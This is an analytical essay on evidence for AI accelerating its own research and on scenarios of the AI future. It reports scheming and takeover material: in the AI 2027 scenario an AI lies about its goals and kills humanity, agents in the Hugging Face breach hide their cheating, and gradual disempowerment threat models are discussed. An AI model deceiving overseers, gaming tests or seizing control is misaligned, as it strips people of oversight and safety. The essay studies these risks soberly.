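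In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, still under human supervision.

### How long a task can AI complete?

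The best-known measure of progress towards such a system is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how their chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

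According to Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, the horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to about twelve hours in early 2026, a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling every three months. But this starting point exaggerates the speed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the same four minutes for GPT-4, which came out a year earlier. Measured from GPT-4, the doubling time is nearly five months.

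The twelve-hour figure, for Claude Opus 4.6, is also very uncertain. METR's margin of error runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving few that could show its limit. The latest figure, from May 2026, is about sixteen hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

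A sixteen-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do two days of a person's job. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% reliability is a low bar and that the chart covers only software. At 80% reliability, Mythos Preview's horizon falls to four hours. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic, because a computer can score them all, none involves working with others, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. METR acknowledges these differences. It also compares its agents with a new employee who doesn't know the project, whereas an experienced colleague might do the same task much faster.

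Figures from real work support the critics. In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report estimated that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By METR's definition, that is a horizon of around two hours instead of sixteen. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and those at Google only on tasks of about 9 minutes. Extending METR's chart to current models gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

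According to the estimate Naam cites, unfamiliarity with a project might explain a tenfold difference, but that leaves a three- to fourfold gap unexplained. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. Even so, success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

A longer time horizon doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its own development, because people could be responsible for all the improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress once, whoever invents it, but Good's loop would require repeated speedups.

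### What the companies report

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on AI self-improvement by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports their claims that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Favaro and Clark also wrote that AI could not yet design, build and train its own successor.

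These figures show that AI has taken over much of the typing, but they provide little evidence about the pace of research. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public the week before, so it had a financial reason to impress people, although it could have made a more impressive claim than admitting that the threshold had not been crossed.

Two of Anthropic's experiments are more informative about research. In one, models tried to make training code run faster. Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speedup, compared with about fourfold for a skilled person. In the other, teams of Claude agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem and were scored on how much of the available performance gap they closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%.

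The agents did the second project from beginning to end, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents could then try many ideas and keep the ones that raised the score. Anthropic itself concluded that its models still fell far short in choosing goals, and that recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable".

OpenAI has published more detail about everyday research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by late summer its researchers were getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human work. In June, the agents had still contributed less than the people. Researchers used agents at every stage from design to analysis, but rarely for high-level planning.

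The agents' success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Their success rate was 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% on launching one, and 25% on writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

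OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the staffing answer implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times (1/0.6) as productive. This is a rough estimate from a hypothetical question, but it is much lower than the increase in code would suggest.

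### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a feedback loop comes from an outside investigation by METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees between August and October 2026. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8.

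METR was confident that the company had not simply started increasing its training compute faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, progress would have sped up by nearly a fifth even without AI's help. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

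Estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method used to analyse the tests, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public improvement came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's conclusion about training compute, because companies also spend money on staff, data and smaller experiments.

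Employees' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive. These estimates deserve little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

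But a company could see only a twofold gain even if individuals see a twelvefold one. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Further gains would then have to come mostly from the 45%, because making the rest instantaneous would raise the overall speed only from 2 to 2.2 times the original.

METR saw no bottleneck in computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress over the next year. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Other researchers can't check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers go faster.

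The investigation found that research has sped up but still depends on people. METR attributes the speed-up mainly to AI that assists people, but sees signs that AI working alone will soon matter more, according to findings thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

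METR also compared only two periods, before and after October 2025. This is enough to show that progress got faster, but not that it keeps getting faster. A single improvement in researchers' tools could produce the same speedup. If the loop is becoming self-sustaining, the next comparison should show another speedup, and later speedups should follow at shorter intervals.

### Testing research judgment

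Better coding may not be enough for AI to take over research, because researchers also need to know which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure this skill separately in *TasteVal*. The model being tested designs experiments for eight AI research problems, and a second AI, always the same one, writes the code and runs the experiments. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard.

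The main result is the models' efficiency relative to experts, based on the computing time each needs to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours when the expert needs 40 is twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

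The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. Over the same period, the models become about 30 times as efficient. This gap could arise if most problems get harder after the first easy gains, so that a model can reach a given score much sooner without getting much further by the end.

Halving the computing time that experiments need is a bit like doubling the supply of chips, so greater efficiency could ease the compute bottleneck. But Good's loop also requires each generation to be better than the last, and faster experiments help only if they lead to better results.

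Jaffe and Sherburn then looked for new ideas by having an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how far they departed from published methods. Most followed existing recipes or combined known parts, and none contained a new component. Neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either, and only 8% of them modified a known one. The test therefore can't show that only people invent things, perhaps because 40 hours on one chip leaves little room for invention.

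Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance, whereas the best human researchers measured how much their results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, although four problems are too few for this to be statistically reliable. Models are improving only gradually at predicting how an experiment will turn out. They have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

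When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, the probability of an explosion driven by better research judgment alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue, and that it applies to research on thousands of chips as well as on one.

### Problems without an easy score

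Agents have done worse when the easy improvements are gone or when they have to work out their own approach. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the agents started from a recent record and could spend up to $10,000 on each attempt. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Two older models made no real progress.

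These gains are much smaller than the 52-fold improvement in Anthropic's experiment because the speedrun code already contained nearly two years of other people's best ideas. Anthropic's starting code had plenty of room for improvement, since a skilled person could make it four times faster. METR estimates that human contestants spend about $2,500 to gain another 1%, so the best agents were competitive on small budgets, though people did better on larger ones.

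In July, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more freedom in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then let agents spend six days and thousands of dollars trying to answer them. Those researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

The agents proposed some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They also gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. The AI reviewers they used to check their work found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished early, with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

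Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and say that some of the team are known for doubting that AI progress will become explosive. One reader pointed out that the software directing the agents might have caused some failures, such as stopping early. If so, better software could fix them without a better model.

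### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Who chose the problem | How agents could tell they were succeeding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety problem | Anthropic's researchers | A scoring rule written by people | Agents closed 97% of the gap, people 23% |
| TasteVal | Outside testers | A score, usually within ten minutes | Best model 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |
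| NanoGPT speedrun | A public contest | Training time | Gains of up to about 1.5% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of unpublished papers | Their own judgment and AI reviewers | Experts rejected both papers |

The agents did best when people had defined the problem and a computer could quickly score each attempt. They could then make up for poor judgment by making more attempts. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and they had no score to reveal when they had abandoned a promising idea.

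TasteVal came from outside the leading companies and produced one of the most favourable results, while OpenAI published many of its own agents' failures, so who ran an experiment matters less than one might expect. Companies can still choose which successes to publish, and METR could see Anthropic's private data but could not publish most of it. The models' age also matters, since agents that failed in July may have much better successors by December.

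None of these experiments asked agents to choose which problems in AI research were worth solving. Anthropic separately tests part of that skill by having models judge 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. Models did worse than human researchers, but the researchers agreed with the official answers only 77% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A skill is hard to train or measure when experts often disagree about the right answer, which may be why agents have improved much faster at running experiments than at deciding which ones matter.

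### Has any system sustained its own improvement?

At the end of November 2025, the management scholar Mohamed El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the intelligence explosion had "exactly zero" recorded instances after sixty years. No AI system had ever kept improving itself without human direction, he wrote, and attempts had brought modest gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off. He added that people had made every major advance in AI design since 2023 and still chose what the models learned from and what counted as success (El Louadi, 2025).

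El Louadi's central claim is still true. The AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI speed up research that people direct, and no published experiment shows a model designing and training a better successor that then does the same. But he also wrote that AI progress showed no sign of self-accelerating improvement, and METR's findings make that much harder to defend. If AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, part of the self-improvement loop is already working, though people still complete it.

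El Louadi's evidence of diminishing returns was weak even at the time. He observed that the industry's yearly spending had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, and by 2025 the best models were scoring about 90%, so their gains had to shrink however fast they were improving. Scores rose quickly on the harder tests that replaced MMLU.

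### Who says the singularity has begun

Several technology leaders made claims in 2026 that went much further than the results of these experiments. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and repeated the claim in July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful, and in May placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. In July, Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", a few days after his company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as expecting it to be "hugely positive".

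Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe, told investors in August that the singularity had begun on January 1. In October Clark told the International Monetary Fund that there was now convincing evidence that it had begun this year.

Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives had defined the word. The criticism was fair in July, and the lack of a definition makes Musk's claim in particular almost impossible to test. It applies less to Clark, who later said he meant AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. The Collisons called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked" and relied mainly on the growth of new businesses among their customers.

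Claims that the singularity has begun are false by Good's definition. His ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, and current agents still lose to skilled researchers at open-ended research. Marcus lists ten things that an AI as good as the best human experts should be able to do, and by his count current systems can do no more than two. He chose and scored the items himself, but Good's standard is so high that even one important failure shows a system hasn't met it.

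Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that Altman believes the threshold has been reached either. He points out that Altman expects AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Altman was more cautious in a 2025 essay, calling the existing feedback a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement.

Kurzweil's definition requires people to merge with superhuman machines, and none of the five declarations claims that this has happened. He predicts the merger for 2045, so anyone who declares the singularity now is either using a different definition or putting it almost two decades earlier than he does.

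Vinge's definition is harder to apply. He expected intelligence greater than ours to drive progress, and in 1993 he thought the human era would end within a month or two of its arrival. By that estimate, if it had arrived on the Collisons' date, the human era would have ended by about March. But the present argument about whether the singularity has begun looks much like the start of his soft takeoff, which people might dispute for years. The cause he expected is missing, because AI contributes to progress but people still direct most of it.

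Clark quoted Vinge's sentence about greater-than-human intelligence driving progress, but most of Clark's examples are of AI helping with particular kinds of work, such as software, mathematics and drug design. Yampolskiy stated the distinction more bluntly: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

Bostrom compared entering the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller might not notice crossing the horizon. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems can't keep learning from experience after training. If his comparison is right, people should distrust any confident claim about whether the singularity has begun.

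James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, was the only person Shivam quotes who agreed with Altman. He cited the Hugging Face breach as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". Marcus replied to such claims that people can still switch the systems off. He is right about the systems we know of, but losing control is only a possible result of a singularity and doesn't define one, since a badly guarded program of modest ability can also escape and a superintelligence might remain under control.

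Clark's looser definition fits mathematics quite well. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers, written by an unreleased model, that addressed more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through and understand the proofs. Machines are already producing results in mathematics faster than people can follow them. Few other fields can move that fast, because their researchers have to wait for experiments to finish or patients to recover.

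## Rival scenarios since 2024

Several detailed scenarios of AI's future have appeared since late 2024. Their writers disagree about how fast AI will change the world and who will control it afterwards, and some doubt that the change will be exceptional. In one essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tries to estimate how much waiting for experiments and patients would slow down even a superhuman scientist.

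### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. It shares its title with Becker's chapter on uploading but is far more hopeful. Amodei imagines AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026.

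Dario Amodei doesn't expect powerful AI to transform the world within days. He argues that extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short, just as extra pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. Cells grow at their own speed, some of the necessary data don't exist yet, and even a superior mind can't reliably predict chaotic systems. Laws and habits change slowly, and physics sets absolute limits.

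Amodei's main forecast concerns biology. He estimates that major discoveries such as CRISPR gene editing, which come about once a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. The same people often make several of them, and biologists had known about CRISPR for some 25 years before anyone turned it into an editing tool. He infers that a lack of ingenuity limits biology more than a lack of equipment does, and that AI could make such discoveries ten times as frequent. That would compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished.

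He expects that by the end of that period doctors will be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and cure most mental illness. He also thinks a 95% fall in cancer and a lifespan of 150 are possible. Both go beyond the trends he wants to compress. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which adds up to a 64% fall over 50 years and 87% over a century. A 95% fall would take almost 150 years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died, and that gain can't be repeated. Amodei acknowledges this and points to drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. Even a 50% increase would extend a 75-year life to only about 112.

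He is less confident about poverty and politics. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year, which is also Nordhaus's threshold for an economic singularity. At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa, at about $2,000 a person, would reach China's present level in roughly ten years.

Amodei sees no reason to think AI will favour democracy by itself. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to secure its chip supply, keep chips from rivals and gain military superiority, while offering AI's benefits to countries that join. This part of his plan could undermine the rest, because a rival that expected to fall permanently behind would have a strong reason to race harder and take more risks.

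Nobody can refute Amodei's essay yet, because the period it forecasts begins only when the AI it describes exists. He would be wrong if biology were still advancing at its old pace ten years after that. He would also be wrong if AI delivered a century of medical progress in a few months, because he would have overestimated the physical limits.

### Altman's gentle takeoff

Eight months later, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had started and that living through it would feel manageable. He described several feedback loops in which researchers use AI to improve AI, profits from AI pay for more data centres, and robots eventually build more robots and chip factories. He expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity as data centres become automated.

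Altman doesn't say how fast any of these loops would run. If the first million humanoid robots doubled in number every year, they would reach a billion in ten years. If they doubled every three months, it would take two and a half years, leaving governments far less time to adapt.

He thought 2026 would probably bring systems that can find new insights, as has happened in mathematics, and that robots that do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. His forecast for the 2030s is much harder to check, because he expects the decade to be much like today in the most important ways and wildly different in other very important ways.

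Altman wants developers to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence so cheap and widespread that no person, company or country has too much of it. He doesn't explain how to do either, or why a company with a decisive lead would give it up. His forecast would be refuted by a catastrophe or by a sudden jump in capability that left one company in control. The Hugging Face breach already counts against his hope of getting through superintelligence "uneventfully". Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by September 2026 OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was warning of new dangers and hoping that the industry would slow down.

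### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. Most of them work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027. Its agents then take over AI research, and each generation speeds up work on the next. The first superhuman coder makes research 4 times as fast as people could manage alone, a superhuman researcher 25 times, and the final superintelligence 2,000 times, so a year's research takes less than four and a half hours.

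In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals a model from OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, and stays only a few months behind. OpenBrain's AI has developed goals of its own, and it lies about research that could expose them. When the public finds out, a few executives and officials have to choose between continuing to use it and returning to a weaker model.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues developing its AI. The AI uses the competition with China to persuade people to deploy it throughout the government and armed forces. Once it has enough robots to do without people, it kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and returns to a design whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence obeys a small committee of executives and officials, which happens to use its power well. China's superintelligence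 is also misaligned, but it is weaker, and the Americans secure its cooperation by offering it resources in deep space.

Even the happy ending therefore leaves nearly everyone dependent on the goodwill of a committee. The team intended the story as a forecast, not a recommendation. Its mechanism would be proved wrong if AI took over most AI research but progress did not speed up sharply. If progress did speed up but the systems stayed obedient, the race ending would have no hostile AI, although a committee could still seize power.

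### A curve that reaches infinity

The team supported the story with a model of when superhuman coders would arrive. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One version of the model extrapolates METR's time horizons at 80% reliability, starting at 15 minutes, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to steady doubling and about the same to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

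On the faster curve, the doubling times are 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. Added together, they come to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, however many doublings there are. The time horizon after t months is

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

which becomes infinite at month 45. This is hyperbolic growth, like that of Kurzweil's countdown chart.

| Months from start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
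|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours (about five working years) |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever its starting point. As titotal points out, AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still reach any target before the end of 2029. Changing the 10% figure to 5% would double the wait to 90 months, yet the model treated 10% as certain. The team also argued for the faster curve on the grounds that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. That is evidence against the faster curve, because earlier releases make recent progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

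The best argument for a curve like this is that an AI able to do any task, however long, has an infinite time horizon. If such an AI will ever exist, the horizon must become infinite at some finite date. This is a good reason to doubt that steady doubling will last forever, but it doesn't support this particular curve or its date. Kokotajlo and Lifland admitted several mistakes and paid titotal $500, but kept their main conclusion.

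Measurements so far are not enough to determine which curve is right. The curves reach 2.2 and 2.9 hours after 14 months. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released about 14 months after the model used as the starting point, was four hours.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

According to titotal, everyone on the team had a median forecast later than 2027 even when the story came out. Their dates moved later during 2025, then earlier again. They now forecast an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The change came partly from new measurements and partly from judgment. Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from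 three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A summer revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), adds two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo assumes that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. It takes 13 months if AI already makes programmers four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, and 44 months if the speedup is only 1.04, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo considers possible.

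Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. But the same people chose the numbers for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the three forecasts were independent.

### How AI 2027 has fared

| AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
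|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
| Leading American company is 3 to 9 months ahead of the others | 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
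| Best Chinese models about six months behind | Four or seven months, in two versions of the summer update |

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By the summer of 2026 the team put it at 70% to 90%. These figures depend on the averaging method. A simple average of the individual predictions for 2025 gives 75%, but almost half of them concern computing power. The team also found an error in a graph it had published with the original forecast.

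In the story, AI makes research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's investigation at Anthropic suggests a figure of 1.6 or 1.7, counting only the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. The figures are close, although they don't measure quite the same thing.

Some sceptics have changed their minds too. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the team's models in 2025 and expected superhuman coders to arrive later than the team forecast, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. It found the story far-fetched at the time, but a year later called many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

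This is a good record for such specific predictions, but nearly all of them describe trends that were already under way, such as rising revenue and better coding. The parts that people dispute most, the explosion and the hidden plot, come later and could still be wrong even if the earlier predictions were right. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate and hide their cheating, but they were trying to pass a test.

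### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argued that people could lose control without any dramatic decision or scheming AI. In their view, companies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Once AI can fill most of these roles, the people who run institutions will have less reason to care what everyone else wants.

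A company that hands its decisions to AI may outcompete one that doesn't. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages depends less on its citizens, and robot soldiers will fire on a crowd if ordered to. AI can also produce culture that spreads because it holds attention, whether or not it is good for anyone. Each change makes the others easier, because rich companies can influence laws and culture can make those laws seem normal. Anyone who opts out becomes poorer or weaker. Kaczynski had described a similar process in the passage that alarmed Joy.

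Kulveit and colleagues give no date, but the process could take years or decades. By the end, perhaps nobody would hold power in the usual sense, since even owners and officials might rely on advice they couldn't check.

Oil states offer some support for the argument, since governments funded by oil often pay less attention to their citizens than governments that need taxes. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and remained one, so institutions built early enough may survive even when governments depend less on their citizens. People might also use their own AI systems to defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because an assistant loyal to one person doesn't stop institutions from competing.

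Rising incomes would not refute these scenarios, because people could be rich and still have little influence. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages soared while labour's share of income fell towards zero. The best counterevidence would be a country where most people had stopped working but voters could still remove the government and change its policies.

### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that machines will replace people so completely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. Researchers can invent new methods quickly, but companies must turn them into products and people must reorganize their work around them. Factory owners who swapped steam engines for electric motors gained little until they redesigned the whole factory.

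Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. People would keep control through ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, without needing perfectly aligned machines. A system that took orders absurdly literally would cause trouble in minor jobs first, so nobody would trust it with important ones. Power would stay with people and existing institutions, though it would not necessarily be shared fairly.

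Economic growth in 2026 fits this account well, while the Hugging Face breach fits it only partly. Weak security and ignored alerts contributed a great deal to the breach, as Narayanan and Kapoor might have expected. But OpenAI was also running powerful agents with safeguards switched off, so companies evidently don't always wait until they have reason to trust a system.

AI research could also be an exception to slow adoption, because the people who build the tools are the first to use them. If research sped up enough, AI might become able to do whole jobs before most companies had reorganized around the current version. The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that many professionals were already using chatbots without waiting for approval.

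Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that by "normal" they didn't mean minor or predictable. In November 2025 they and members of the AI 2027 team published a list of points on which they agreed. Both groups expect AI to behave like a normal technology until it reaches a strong form of human-level ability, but they agree that such an AI would not behave like one if it arrived soon. They also agree that alignment is unsolved and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Their remaining dispute is largely about whether such AI is near. In July 2026, AI agents failed at open-ended research in an experiment that Kapoor helped to run, which suggested that AI had not quite reached that level. The normal-technology view would be wrong if, within a few years, AI were running hospitals, courts and power stations with little supervision.

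### A plan to delay superintelligence

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that it wants to come true. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the scenario, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by ten years. In its announcement, the project calls *AI 2040* a recommendation, not a prediction, and says that without the delay, superintelligence would have arrived in the story in 2030.

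Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to catch the other cheating. The two governments license all sales of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of AI together and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Billions of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Around 2040, if people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while human governments still make policy.

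The plan can't be much slower, because treaties break down and the hidden 1.5% of chips could produce a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms will also keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous system, nobody can verify a ban.

Even with this slowdown, change would be faster than at any time in history. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced an interview with Kokotajlo, say that in the scenario output is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Everyone else lives on a citizens' dividend, which Alexander says rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The dividend grows 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubled every year would grow only fourfold. It is tied to computing power and adjusted for extreme deflation, so the larger figure is a poor guide to how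 well people would live.

The plan also depends on unusually good politics. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. A reader of the announcement objected that a government that really believed superintelligence was near would take over the AI companies instead of leaving them private. Another weak point is that both countries are supposed to destroy the data centres built under the deal if it collapses, but each would have a strong reason to let the other go first.

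The team gives the plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does, which leaves a 4% to 17% chance that the plan happens and catastrophe is avoided. The plan would be unworkable if dangerous AI could be trained cheaply and in secret. If progress slowed by itself, the plan would be unnecessary, and Alexander concedes that he is "wrong about everything" if the 2040s bring only a few clever gadgets.

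### Hotz and the three-month chip

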